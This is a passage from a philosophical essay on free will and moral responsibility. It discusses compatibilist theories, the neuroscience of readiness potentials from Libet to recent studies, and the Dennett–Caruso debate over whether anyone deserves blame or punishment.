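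Strawson also had a quicker argument, that no coherent thesis could imply that everyone is abnormal. Paul Russell objected that the word "abnormal" hides a gap in this reasoning. Not everyone can have unusually poor eyesight, but everyone could go blind, and likewise everyone could lack the capacities that responsibility requires. Pamela Hieronymi defends Strawson in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020). On her reading, what people demand of one another depends on what people can ordinarily do, so if their capacities shrank, the demands would too. Russell seems right about the logic, but he has shown only that universal incapacity is conceivable. An incompatibilist still has to show that determinism would bring it about. People could still follow an argument or keep a promise if determinism were true.

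### Guidance control

Fischer accepts Frankfurt's conclusion that responsibility does not require alternatives, and also takes seriously van Inwagen's argument that determinism would remove them. The introduction to *Four Views on Free Will* defines his position, *semicompatibilism*, as the view that determinism is compatible with responsibility, whether or not it is compatible with every kind of free will. One of Fischer's motives is that responsibility should not "hang on a thread". People shouldn't have to stop holding one another responsible if physicists announce that determinism is true. Fischer's *Replies* discusses Randolph Clarke's response that this idea might equally lead someone to revise the concept of responsibility, as Manuel Vargas recommends.

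Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out the theory in their 1998 book, also called *Responsibility and Control*. A learner in a car with dual controls steers to the right. If she had tried to go anywhere else, the instructor would have taken over and turned the car to the right. She lacks *regulative control*, which would require an alternative, but she does guide the car. Fischer and Ravizza hold that responsibility requires only this *guidance control*, which has two conditions:

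- **Reasons-responsiveness:** the act comes from a mechanism that is moderately responsive to reasons.
- **Ownership:** the mechanism is the person's own.

To apply the first condition, we identify the kind of process that actually produced the act, such as ordinary deliberation, then keep it fixed and imagine that the person had different reasons. Black's interference would be a different process from Jones's deliberation, so we can ignore it. The process must be *receptive* to reasons, meaning that through it the person would recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense to other people. It must also be *reactive*, but only weakly, meaning that in at least one possible situation it would lead the person to do otherwise because there was a good enough reason to.

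A person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. She learns from experience that her choices affect the world, and comes to see herself as a fair target of the reactive attitudes when she acts from that mechanism.

Nadia probably meets both conditions. She waited until her sister was in the shower, which shows she was weighing the risk of being seen, and she would have left the purse alone if her sister had been watching. She would not be responsible if no reason could have stopped her and her craving would have driven her to the purse even in front of her sister and a policeman.

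Fischer and Ravizza require only that a mechanism could react to one good reason, which seems too weak. Mele imagined an agoraphobic man who would leave his house if it caught fire but not for his daughter's wedding. By their standard his mechanism is reactive, so he might be to blame for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza answer that if a mechanism can react to one good reason, it can react to any. This is hard to believe of fears and cravings, which can override some reasons but not others. It would be better to let Nadia's responsibility vary with how wide a range of good reasons she would have acted on. Dennett's broad method already works roughly like this.

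Mele also found a problem with ownership, which *Replies* (Fischer and Ravizza, 2000) addresses at the start. In the example, Phil has become a committed hard determinist. He presumably no longer thinks that anyone, including himself, is a fair target of resentment, so he seems to fail the ownership condition. But Nadia should not escape blame just because reading d'Holbach has persuaded her of hard determinism.

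Carolina Sartorio offers a more recent theory of this kind in *Causation and Free Will* (2016). Fischer and Ravizza say responsibility depends on what actually happens, but they test for it by asking what would have happened if the reasons had been different. Sartorio considers only the actual causes of the act, and she counts the absence of a reason as one of them. Nadia took the money partly because nobody was watching. If the absence of a witness helped cause the theft, her sensitivity to reasons is part of its actual history.

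### Recognising the true and the good

Susan Wolf thinks responsibility also requires that a person's deepest desires and values be in touch with reality, a condition that Frankfurt and Watson leave out. In "Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility" (1987), she described JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up at his father's side, comes to admire him, and as an adult sends people to prison or to their deaths on a whim. He wants to be moved by the desires he acts on, and he approves of them when he reflects. Frankfurt and Watson would have to call him free, but Wolf thinks he is not responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that what he does is wrong.

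In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), Wolf argued that a person is responsible only if she can recognise what is true and good and act accordingly. Praise and blame therefore have different requirements. Someone too kind to steal from her sister deserves credit even though she could not have done otherwise, because she does the right thing for the right reasons. Someone who does wrong deserves blame only if she was able to do right.

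The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy examines an argument for this asymmetry. If Nadia is to blame for stealing, she ought not to have stolen. If she ought not to have stolen, she must have been able not to, since nobody has a duty to do the impossible. So she is to blame only if she was able to refrain. No parallel argument applies to praise, because a person who acts well has done what she ought to do. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid would have objected. When an ancient author wrote that Cato was good because he could not be otherwise, Reid remarked that this praised Cato's constitution, which Cato had not made.

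Nadia passes the first part of Wolf's test, because she hid what she was doing and knew why she had to hide it. Whether she is to blame depends on whether she could have acted on that knowledge. An incompatibilist can use van Inwagen's argument again at this point, so Wolf, unlike Fischer, has to explain how a wrongdoer whose actions were determined could have done right.

JoJo is a harder case than Wolf allows. Watson describes loathing an American Nazi he saw in a television documentary. He did not think of the man as someone who might respond to moral criticism, and found him "all the more detestable for that". People seem to think that blame requires someone who can take it in, but also that the most deeply corrupt people deserve it most. Dennett's Moral Agents Club admits people who are well informed and moved by reasons, and it is not clear whether JoJo would get in.

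### Where Dennett differs

Fischer and Dennett agree about most of what matters in Nadia's case. In his review of *Freedom Evolves*, Fischer wrote that responsibility depends on a kind of sensitivity to reasons, which people can have without libertarian freedom, and Dennett agrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Dennett with Frankfurt and Watson among those who think the free will worth wanting does not require the freedom to do otherwise.

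Fischer and Dennett disagree about the words "could have done otherwise", which Fischer is willing to give up and Dennett keeps in their everyday sense. In *Natural Freedom*, his reply to Fischer and two other critics, Dennett says that he and Taylor chose to sidestep the main argument for incompatibilism instead of refuting it. He grants that philosophers can define kinds of free will that determinism would rule out, but denies that those kinds matter. Fischer complained that Dennett uses "freedom" for several different things without separating them, and he has a point, since "regulative" and "guidance" control are much clearer terms. But Dennett can explain why Nadia's sister is probably right when she says, "You could have just asked me for the money," and why she doesn't need to know any physics to say so, while a semicompatibilist leaves in doubt whether she is right.

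Dennett and Strawson disagree about whether the whole practice of holding people responsible needs a justification. Strawson criticised an "optimist" who defends blame and punishment only by their good effects on behaviour. He accepted these effects, but wrote that our practices "do not merely exploit our natures, they express them". He thought that people can criticise and reform particular forms of blame, but that the general framework of reactive attitudes comes with human society and needs no outside justification, just as we can draw a particular conclusion from experience without first justifying learning from experience in general. He also argued that even if we could choose whether to keep these attitudes, we would have to decide by what human life would gain or lose, and the truth of determinism would be irrelevant.

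Dennett is closer to the optimist. He defends the practice because people live better in a community whose members hold one another to account, and he would want to know whether blaming addicted people helps them to control themselves. For Strawson, the sister's resentment is an appropriate response to Nadia's disregard for her, whether or not it is useful. Strawson's view is truer to how resentment feels, but it gives him little to say to Pereboom, who has felt resentment too and asks whether it is ever deserved. Dennett accepts that the practice needs defending, so he must explain how blame justified by its usefulness can also be deserved.

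## Does neuroscience show that conscious choice does no work?

Blaming Nadia can help her control herself only if what she thinks affects what she does. She seemed to be thinking when she waited for her sister to get into the shower. But if her brain had already begun the theft by then, and would have gone through with it whatever she thought, her deliberation made no difference. Some scientists believe experiments have shown that conscious choice in general makes no difference to what people do.

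Their argument treats two claims as one. The first is that choices have causes in the brain, which Dennett always accepted. The second is that those causes *bypass* the person's reasons and deliberation, so that she would have done the same thing whatever she had thought. Only bypassing would undermine Dennett's account. The neuroscientist William Newsome writes in *Neuroscience, Explanation, and the Problem of Free Will* that he would be worried if his mental states had no causes. For him, being free means that his beliefs, values and memories are among the causes of what he does. Kim's exclusion argument was meant to show on philosophical grounds that they cannot be, and the experiments are supposed to show it by measurement.

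### Libet's clock

Scientists have known since 1965 that a slow electrical change on the scalp, the *readiness potential*, can begin a second or more before a voluntary movement. The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether the conscious urge to move begins that early.

*Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) reports results from five students. Each watched a spot of light circle a screen once every 2.56 seconds, like a fast second hand. After one full circle, the student flicked the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. Most of the time they were told to let the urge appear by itself, without planning. They then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge. Electrodes recorded the readiness potential, and a computer averaged the recordings over 40 movements.

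The students timed the urge to move at about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active. The readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge, or 800 if they had done some planning. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can start a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision.

Libet still left room for free will, because he thought people had time to veto the movement. But a veto has causes too. In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) let people choose between pressing a key quickly and holding back for a moment, and found that earlier brain activity predicted the decision to hold back. This counts against the view that the veto comes from outside the chain of causes, but Dennett's account never depended on that view.

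Later studies have generally confirmed that the readiness potential begins before the reported urge, but the timing of the urge is less certain. In *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?*, a review by neuroscientists and philosophers, Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues (2023) conclude that Libet's clock method is inaccurate and that the time of conscious intention is "still elusive". In one attempt to repeat the whole experiment, people placed the urge 105 milliseconds later than Libet's students had. People also give earlier times when experimenters ask about an "urge" instead of an "intention". But errors of this size would not close the gap Libet found between the readiness potential and the reported urge, and the later time in the repeat experiment would widen it.

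A better objection is that the students had already consciously decided to flick their wrists when they agreed to the task. As *The performance of mind* (2026) points out, only their awareness of the exact moment came late. They also had no reason to prefer one moment to another, because the instructions were designed to exclude such reasons. An experiment like this therefore can't show that brain processes bypass people's reasons.

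### Predicting a button press

In 2008, Soon, Brass and colleagues extended the gap from a fraction of a second to several seconds in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*. People lay in a brain scanner and watched letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right hand, then indicated which letter had been showing when they decided. A computer program learned which patterns of brain activity went with each hand.

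Two regions, one at the very front of the brain and one in the parietal cortex, carried information about the choice seven seconds before the person pressed the button. The scanner detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind neural activity, so Soon and colleagues estimated the true lead at up to ten seconds, which is too long to be explained by someone misreading a clock.

The predictions were poor, however. Guessing would be right half the time, and the graphs for these early regions show the program's accuracy above that but below 60 per cent. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, a follow-up with a more powerful scanner, reports accuracy of up to 57 per cent. That is too low to show that the choice was already settled. People may just have been leaning slightly towards one hand, and the leaning may have changed before they acted.

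Dennett would be unwise to rely on the predictions staying poor. Using electrodes inside the brains of twelve people, researchers have already predicted a decision to move with over 80 per cent accuracy 700 milliseconds before the person reported making it. But even accurate prediction would not show bypassing. A woman may know what her husband will order before he opens the menu because she knows what he likes, and his tastes are still the reason he orders it. To establish bypassing, an experimenter would have to show that the choice stays the same when the person's reasons change.

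*The “free will” experiment* (Why Evolution Is True, 2010) quotes John-Dylan Haynes, one of the experimenters, as admitting that scanners can't study decisions like buying a house or taking a job very well. In the same post, he finds it implausible that free will steps in at the last moment, and he is probably right if "free will" means something separate from the rest of the brain.

### Noise that looks like preparation

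Libet and many later researchers interpreted the readiness potential as a sign that the brain had begun to prepare the movement. Schurger, Sitta and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, suggested that most of it could be noise. They argued that when someone has to move soon but has no reason to pick any particular moment, random fluctuations may determine when they move.

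In their model, a quantity *x* stands for activity in the brain's motor system. In each short interval Δ*t*, it changes by

(*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + random noise.

*I* is a weak, steady push towards moving, which comes from the person having agreed to move at some point. The term *kx* is a leak, which drains activity faster as *x* grows. After a while the push and the leak roughly balance, and *x* fluctuates just below the threshold for movement. Eventually the noise takes *x* over the threshold, and the person moves.

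This would produce something like the readiness potential because of how researchers calculate it. They line up many recordings by the moment of movement and average what came before. Every recording in the average therefore ends with *x* crossing the threshold. Since *x* changes gradually, it had usually been rising for some time before it crossed, so the average shows a smooth climb. Many similar rises fell back without reaching the threshold, but the average leaves these out because no movement followed. The smooth climb therefore doesn't show that movement was inevitable once *x* started to rise.

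Schurger and colleagues adjusted the model to match how long people waited before moving in Libet's task. With the same settings, the model also reproduced the shape of the readiness potential very closely. They tested a new prediction in a second experiment, in which a click sometimes interrupted people while they were waiting and they had to press the button at once. If activity is always drifting towards the threshold and away from it, people should respond fastest when the click comes while activity is near the threshold. The fastest third of responses did follow a drift that resembled the readiness potential and began well before the click. Because people couldn't foresee the click, this earlier drift could not have been preparation for responding to it.

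In this model, nothing in the brain counts as a decision to move until *x* crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. People report the urge at about the same time, so consciousness may not lag behind the decision. Schurger and colleagues cautioned that this is a possible explanation of the readiness potential, which they had not proved.

### A thousand dollars for charity

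If the readiness potential comes from noise settling a choice that reasons leave open, it should shrink or disappear when people have reasons to prefer one option. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues tested this on 18 people in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019). On each trial, two charities appeared on a screen, and the person pressed a left or right key. In some blocks, they chose which charity would receive $1,000, while in others each charity would get $500 whichever key they pressed.

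People took the deliberate choices, which had consequences, seriously, spending about 2.3 seconds on them, compared with 1 second on the arbitrary choices, which made no difference. They picked the charity they had earlier rated higher in 91 per cent of the deliberate choices and 52 per cent of the arbitrary ones, which is close to chance. Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary choices and none before the deliberate ones.

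The first statistical test on the deliberate choices was inconclusive. The researchers found moderate evidence that the potential was missing only after they changed the stretch of recording they used as a baseline. They also measured the slope of the signal in the last second, which doesn't depend on the baseline. It was significant in 14 of the 18 people for arbitrary choices, but in only 5 for deliberate ones.

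If the readiness potential is missing when people choose for reasons, it is not evidence that such choices are made before people start to think. The café thief's choice was much more like the choice between charities than like a flick of the wrist. The study does not show that deliberate choices begin in consciousness, however. Other brain activity must precede them, and some of it is surely unconscious.

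### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about what the readiness potential is. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found that brain recordings become less variable before people act on their own initiative, which suggests some consistent preparation as well as noise. There are also alternatives to Schurger's model. One, in which activity climbs in a straight line at a rate that varies randomly from trial to trial, fits much of the same data.

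Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) tested in *Probing for intentions* whether the early part of the readiness potential accompanies a conscious intention. People pressed the space bar whenever they liked after about three seconds. On roughly half the trials, a tone signalled them to stop, and they then said whether they had already been preparing to move. Earlier studies had found a build-up before the tone when people answered yes. When Gavenas and colleagues excluded the trials on which people failed to stop in time, the build-up was unrelated to people's answers. When they included the failures with the "yes" trials, the earlier result returned, so it had probably come from movements that were already under way.

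A follower of Libet could accept this finding, since Libet also thought the early potential was unconscious. But he thought it was the start of the act, whereas Gavenas and colleagues think noise best explains their results, and that people can sometimes become aware of this noise when asked.

The sceptical interpretation still has defenders. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* (2026) grants that the readiness potential may not mark the true start of an action, and relies instead on the longer lead that Soon and colleagues found. That lead is real, but it comes from the experiment with the weakest predictions. In November 2026, Enikos' *Το μυστήριο της ελεύθερης βούλησης* (2026), a Greek news report, described a study in the journal *Imaging Neuroscience* which found that the brain handles free and imposed choices in strikingly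 similar ways. Dennett would expect some similarity, because on his view a person uses the same machinery to follow an instruction and to make up her own mind. The finding would be disturbing if freedom required a separate brain mechanism that works only when nobody is giving orders.

*Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) explains why the dispute has lasted so long. It cites a proposal that several features together make an action voluntary: the agent is conscious of it, it is spontaneous, no external event immediately triggers it, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. Most experiments have studied only one of these features. Libet's task maximised spontaneity, but Dennett's account of responsibility depends on responding to reasons.

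### How big is the self?

Dennett thought Libet's interpretation was wrong regardless of the argument about noise. To say that a participant's brain decided before *she* did, we have to suppose that she is somewhere else and learns of the decision later. Dennett called this imaginary place the *Cartesian Theater*, where everything in the brain comes together and a person becomes conscious of it. Few scientists would say they believe in such a place. But if there isn't one, there is no single instant at which she becomes conscious of the urge, and no reason to treat the earlier brain activity as the work of something other than her.

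In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett argued that a self is spread over much of the brain and over time, so the processes that lead up to a decision are part of the person making it. He had warned in *Elbow Room*, "If you make yourself really small, you can externalize virtually everything". If someone identifies herself only with a moment of awareness, then her memories, her habits and most of her thinking belong to something else. Practical Ethics' *Who's this 'we', Dr Soon?* (2008) makes a similar reply to the scanner experiment. Whether "we" choose freely depends on whether the word refers to our conscious selves, our whole minds, or our bodies and brains as well.

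In one of Dennett's examples, a worker feeds sheets of metal into a punch press. To protect her hands, she has cuffed them to levers that jerk them clear each time the press comes down. She no longer has to think about moving them, but she keeps them out of the press intentionally, because of a choice she made weeks ago. Dennett thought a volunteer in Libet's experiment does much the same. She consciously decides to follow the instructions, then lets some piece of brain tissue determine when she moves. A scanner may detect that tissue's activity before she does, but the only lesson Dennett drew was that you shouldn't play rock, paper, scissors for high stakes against Soon while your brain is being scanned.

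The philosopher Stephen Morris thinks the evidence favours the view that unconscious processes always produce our specific actions, and that an earlier conscious plan would not give us enough control. He imagines two people who have each consciously planned to rob a bank. Outside the bank, unconscious processes make one go in and the other go home. Morris argues that if consciousness contributed only the plan, neither acted freely at the decisive moment.

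This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that having made a plan is enough, but the story leaves out why the second man went home. Perhaps he saw a child in the queue and lost his nerve, without putting the thought into words. Then his unconscious processes were responding to a good reason, and he deserves some credit for having a brain that does so. If those processes would have sent him home whatever he saw, he was just lucky. This distinction matters more to Dennett's account than a rule about consciousness does.

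Morris argues that if a person includes her unconscious processes, a man who kills somebody while sleepwalking seems to have killed as freely as anyone else. Morris suggests that Dennett would excuse him because the sleepwalker would not, and should not, agree to be punished. But Morris also describes a man raised in a caste system who believes that commoners who touch royal property should die. The man drinks from a cup he finds by a river, learns that it is the king's, and accepts his execution. He is competent and consents, yet he plainly doesn't deserve to be punished.

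The cup example shows that consent is a poor test of guilt, but Dennett has a better way to excuse both men. The man by the river didn't know what he was touching. The sleepwalker cannot recognize who is in front of him or understand what he is doing, and nothing he cares about when awake can stop him. So a large self is not enough for responsibility, because the processes inside it must also work together in a way that lets the person respond to reasons. Newsome would add a restriction, since he doesn't count himself free when he acts on prejudices or fears he is unaware of. That seems too strict for skilled or habitual acts, but it is a fair reason not to count everything in the brain as equally one's own.

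Morris's most general complaint is that Dennett saves free will only by weakening it. Morris thinks people want to punish a conscious self that controls the brain, and that if Dennett denies this self exists, nobody is left who deserves to suffer for what they did. Dennett's view would then differ from hard determinism only in vocabulary. Dennett admitted that this would be the only difference between him and a hard determinist who accepted his reasons for holding people responsible. The complaint is serious, but it is about what people deserve, which measurements of the readiness potential can't settle.

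### Sapolsky's neuron

Robert Sapolsky, a biologist at Stanford, also thinks the arguments about Libet miss the point, though he draws the opposite conclusion from Dennett's. In *Determined* (2023), he compares them to judging a film by its last three minutes. Even if Libet was wrong and people consciously form an intention before their brains begin to act on it, Sapolsky still wants to know where the intention came from.

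Sapolsky answers by working backwards. What the café thief did depended on which neurons were active a second earlier, which depended partly on what he had seen and smelled in the minutes before and on his hormone levels that day. Their effect on him depended on how the past months had shaped his brain, and before that his adolescence, childhood, time in the womb and genes. His ancestors' culture also mattered, because it influenced how his parents raised him. Sapolsky challenges believers in free will to show him a neuron, or a whole brain, that produced behaviour independently of this history. Nobody can, and he concludes that there is no free will and that nobody deserves blame or praise.

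The challenge defeats moral levitation, but Dennett never claimed that any neuron is independent of a person's history, and it is hard to see what use one would be. A neuron independent of the thief's history would be independent of everything he had learned about money, owners and promises, so it could not help him recognise a reason to hand the wallet in. Sapolsky's list of causes also includes the ones that Dennett thought make people responsible, such as a mother who asks her son why he took the toy and waits for an answer.

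Sapolsky has another, more damaging argument, about luck. In *Elbow Room*, Dennett had compared life to a marathon in which some runners start a little ahead. He thought the early advantage would hardly matter, because luck averages out in the long run. Sapolsky replies that luck doesn't average out, because each piece of bad luck makes the next more probable. A baby whose mother took crack cocaine during pregnancy, for example, is likely to grow up poor, and does not usually get a rich family and good doctors to make up for it. Sapolsky is plainly right, and Dennett's marathon is a bad model of many lives.

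The two men later debated the question in public. Dennett maintained that responsibility depends on whether people can control themselves now, however they acquired that ability. In 2017 he had already answered a similar argument from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Waller describes two women, Ann and Barbara, who face the same choice. Barbara chooses well and Ann chooses badly, and Waller attributes the difference to factors Ann could not control. Dennett replied that their brains might be equally good and that something like a coin flip might have made the difference. In that case, Ann's brain would not need repair. Everyone has to take such chances, and Dennett saw nothing unfair in holding Ann responsible for the result.

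This answer works for people whose abilities are equal, but not for Sapolsky's baby, whose bad luck may leave her with less self-control than other people have. Dennett would excuse her if she had too little self-control, and would otherwise hold her responsible even though she has to try harder than her neighbours. Whether that is fair is a good question, but Galen Strawson had already raised it in his Basic Argument without appealing to neuroscience. Sapolsky's biology shows in detail how much of a person's character comes from things she never chose, but it gives no further support for the inference that she therefore deserves no blame.

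### A tumour in the frontal lobe

Some changes in the brain do take away a person's control. In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a forty-year-old American schoolteacher who had begun to collect pornography, some of it involving children, and had made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. He said he had never been attracted to children before. A court convicted him and gave him a choice between a treatment programme and prison. He badly wanted to avoid prison, but he propositioned women at the treatment centre and the staff expelled him.

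The night before he was due to be sentenced, he went to hospital with a headache, afraid that he would rape his landlady. He had trouble balancing and could not copy simple drawings. A scan showed a large tumour pressing on his right orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps people restrain impulses. After surgeons removed it, the urges disappeared and he completed a treatment programme. Some months later, he began secretly collecting pornography again. Another scan showed that the tumour had grown back, and the urges disappeared again after surgeons removed it.

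He knew that what he was doing was wrong, and he had tried to hide it. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, he remained *receptive* to reasons but had become much less able to *react* to them. At the treatment centre, even the near certainty of prison did not stop him. On a compatibilist account, this is a loss of control, and it came in degrees. His early secrecy suggests that at first he could still adjust his behaviour to the risk of discovery, so a compatibilist might reduce his blame for the first offences without removing it.

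One patient can't show how often tumours have such effects, and most people with damage to this region never molest anyone. But the urges came and went with the tumour twice, which is much better evidence that the tumour caused them than a single scan of an offender's brain would be.

Harris, by contrast, regards a brain disorder as just a special case of physical events producing thoughts and actions. He thinks a full account of an ordinary offender's brain would excuse him as surely as the tumour excuses the schoolteacher. Dennett had dealt with this reasoning in "Mechanism and Responsibility", in discussing the man whose lesion stopped him from saying "father". The tumour excuses the schoolteacher because it damaged an ability he used to have and regained when surgeons removed the tumour. Physical causes produced everything he did before, during and after the tumour, but it was only while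 he had it that the threat of prison could not stop him.

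## Can anyone deserve blame or punishment if determinism is true?

The schoolteacher's tumour is a reason to excuse him, because it damaged his self-control. Most offenders have no such excuse. Suppose Ruth keeps the accounts of a children's hospice. Over three years she moves 180,000 euros of its money into her own account and spends it on holidays and a better flat. She is healthy and clever, her parents treated her well, and she carefully hides the transfers from the auditors.

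On Dennett's view, Ruth deserves punishment because she knew the rules and could control herself. Gregg Caruso disagrees, because he thinks nobody deserves punishment, whatever they have done. They debated this in the magazine *Aeon* in October 2018, and then at book length in *Just Deserts*.

### Caruso's case against desert

Caruso accepts that a normal adult like Ruth differs from someone with Alzheimer's disease or a severe mental illness, and he thinks compatibilists have described the difference well. But he denies that this difference is enough for basic desert, because the reasons that moved Ruth, and the likes and dislikes that gave them their force, came from factors ultimately beyond her control. The distant past and the laws of nature fixed them if determinism is true, and she would not have controlled any chance involved either. Caruso therefore calls himself a hard incompatibilist,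 as Why Evolution Is True's *Free will and moral responsibility* (2018) notes.

Caruso mainly argues against *retributivism*, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer because they have knowingly done wrong, even if their suffering does nobody any good. He thinks this view dominates the American legal system and is never justified. A society that rejected it could still stop Ruth from stealing again and demand an explanation from her.

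In his foreword to Caruso and Dennett's book, Pereboom adapts one of Kant's thought experiments to isolate basic desert. A man murders everybody else on a remote island. He is too full of hatred to reform, he can't leave, and nobody will ever visit. Punishing him would protect no one and teach no one a lesson. People who think he still deserves to suffer believe in basic desert.

Caruso thinks most people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when their suffering does no good. Dennett doubted this. Kant held that we should execute murderers even on the eve of the end of the world, and Dennett suspected that almost nobody today would agree. He admitted that he too felt the urge to see villains suffer, as when a film villain escapes to his private island and we want a shark to eat him. But he thought that on the last day of the world we would have no duty to make villains suffer, and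 might even have a duty to stop others from doing so.

### The Moral Agents Club

Dennett called retributivism "a hopeless muddle", but he kept the word "desert". Suppose a friend breaks a promise that you had arranged your week around, and he has no excuse. Dennett thought you would be right to blame him for what he did, rather than to improve him. But he also thought we should keep the practice of promising because life without it would be much worse. He told Caruso that if this kind of desert isn't basic, "so much the worse for basic desert".

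Dennett treated moral responsibility in general the same way. Competent adults belong to his Moral Agents Club, which he regarded as a human invention. Members get political freedom and other people's trust. In return, they accept being held to account and must look after their own competence, so we can blame them for getting drunk or letting someone dupe them.

Dennett's favourite comparison was sport. A footballer who commits a serious foul deserves a red card, and the referee decides this by looking only at what the player did. Football has red cards at all because the game would fall apart without them. The law can separate these two questions in the same way. The judge asks whether Ruth took the money knowingly and in control of herself, while legislators ask what a system of penalties achieves. Pereboom thinks that lawyers and judges in such a system could reasonably call her penalty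 deserved, even if they never thought about its effects.

In *Exchange on Waller's "Against Moral Responsibility"* (2012), a discussion with Dennett and Bruce Waller, Tom Clark objected to the term "just deserts" because he thought it strongly suggests that an offender's suffering is good in itself, which Dennett did not believe. People can call a football penalty deserved without believing this. But hardly anyone wants a player to suffer for a foul, whereas many people want criminals to suffer, so calling a punishment deserved is more likely to mislead in a courtroom than in football.

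Waller thought the whole game of moral responsibility was unfair. In *Dennett Review of "Against Moral Responsibility"* (2012), Dennett replied that nobody has to play, since anyone who dislikes the rules can live as a hermit. Waller answered that someone who dislikes football can take up backgammon, but social animals have no alternative to living in society. Lemos compares Dennett's argument to the Godfather's offer that nobody can refuse.

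Waller and Lemos are right about this, because staying in society shows only that people prefer it to a desert island. Dennett's better argument was that players keep revising the rules of their games, and the rules that survive are probably about as fair as rules can be. But their fairness depends on who revises them. Prisoners in a rich country have very little say in its criminal law, and in many American states they cannot even vote.

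### Would the rules allow punishing the innocent?

In *Just Deserts*, Dennett described his position as a contractualist variation on rule utilitarianism, the best-known form of *rule consequentialism*. Rule consequentialists choose rules by what happens when a whole society lives by them, then judge each act by whether it follows those rules, rather than by its own results as act consequentialists do. Dennett's version is contractualist because people accept the rules, at least tacitly, in return for the benefits.

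Critics of consequentialism often imagine a sheriff who can prevent a deadly riot by framing an innocent man. If only the results of each act matter, it seems the sheriff should frame him. Dennett can use his two levels to answer this objection. A referee who sent off an innocent player to calm an angry crowd would be breaking the rules, even if it worked. And nobody designing the game would give referees that power, because players could no longer avoid a red card by playing fairly.

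John Rawls had made the same point about the law in his 1955 paper "Two Concepts of Rules". He imagined an institution called "telishment", whose officials may secretly punish innocent people whenever they think it useful. People there could never tell whether a convicted man had done anything wrong, and they would have reason to fear the officials as well as the criminals, so a society choosing its rules by their results would almost certainly reject it.

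This protects innocent people in practice, but only because of how institutions happen to work. A believer in basic desert can say more simply that the sheriff's victim has done nothing to deserve punishment. Dennett also accepted some penalties for people who are not at fault. He defended strict liability laws, which rule out bad luck as an excuse, because they make pharmacists and crane operators more careful. If good results can justify fining a pharmacist for a mistake she could not have avoided, we may wonder why they could never justify jailing her. Dennett's best reply is the contractualist one that she chose her profession knowing its terms, while the sheriff's victim never accepted a rule under which officials could frame him.

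### Does luck even out?

Rules that protect the innocent can still be unfair to the guilty if some people find them much harder to follow. Dennett's comparison of life to a marathon was meant to answer this objection, since a staggered start that would be unfair in a sprint hardly matters in a marathon. Waller called it absurd to suppose that luck averages out, and gave examples of early advantages that led to further ones. A confident child, for instance, tries harder at school, does better, and becomes more confident.

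Dennett replied in his review that such examples prove little, however many there are. In a country of 300 million people, 3 million might have lives in which good or bad luck kept compounding. Waller could keep collecting true stories from those 3 million, and luck might still even out for the other 99 per cent. Dennett thought that something like this could be true because societies work to even out luck. Teachers offer extra help to children who are going wrong, and he guessed that the Boy Scouts had turned millions of boys away from crime. Parents also take more trouble over moral education if they know that others will one day hold their children responsible.

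Dennett's point about examples is correct, but he invented the 99 per cent figure. To defend his marathon analogy, he needed evidence that people's starting points do little to predict where they end up, and he gave none. Caruso points out that prisons are full of people who have faced trauma, poverty and social disadvantage all their lives. Clark added that life never resets the way a league table returns to zero each new season.

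Dennett's reply also changes the argument, because luck evened out by itself in the original marathon but now evens out only when officials help the runners who fall behind. If the fairness of blame depends on that help, blame is less fair in a society that doesn't provide it. Dennett came close to saying so in 2017, when he endorsed a proposal by his Tufts colleague Erin Kelly. She argued that an unjust society may still have to lock up dangerous people whom it has failed, but that it owes them compensation, such as education, health care and the chance of a job.

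### Luck all the way down

Neil Levy thinks luck would rule out responsibility even if everyone had the same start. In *Hard Luck* (2011), he argued that luck, not the causal structure of the universe, makes free will impossible, according to Bailey's review of the book. He distinguishes two kinds of luck. *Constitutive* luck is luck in what you are like, including your genes and upbringing. *Present* luck is luck around the time you act, such as whether a certain thought occurs to you.

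Levy's argument, the *luck pincer*, applies to Ruth as follows. If she stole because of the character that her genes and upbringing gave her, that was constitutive luck. She may have changed her character since then, but only through earlier choices, which came from the character she started with, depended on what happened to influence her at the time, or both. So luck of one kind or the other affected everything that led to the theft, and Levy thinks both kinds remove responsibility.

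*What's Luck Got to do with the Luck Pincer?* rejects both steps, arguing that some morally significant acts involve neither kind of luck and that luck does not always remove responsibility. The second objection seems stronger, since it is hard to find an act that owes nothing to the agent's genes or upbringing.

In *Daniel Dennett & Gregg Caruso*, an excerpt from their book, Dennett and Caruso (2021) argue about whether skill can overcome luck. Dennett says people know about luck and can plan for it. They can get glasses for bad eyesight, avoid temptation, and stay off the roads when black ice is forecast. Caruso finds this naive about disadvantages that are harder to correct than bad eyesight. He imagines a thirteen-year-old boy in a war zone who must join one of two armed groups or watch soldiers massacre his family for staying neutral. Caruso thinks most of us would become killers in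 the boy's place.

Caruso also argues, following Levy, that becoming skilled is a matter of luck, and that more luck cannot undo luck. Dennett agreed that undoing luck takes work and skill. He expected Caruso to object that only lucky people have the personality for hard work, and replied that a lazy person might still meet a devoted coach, or have a brush with death that changes him. But Caruso can count both events as luck too.

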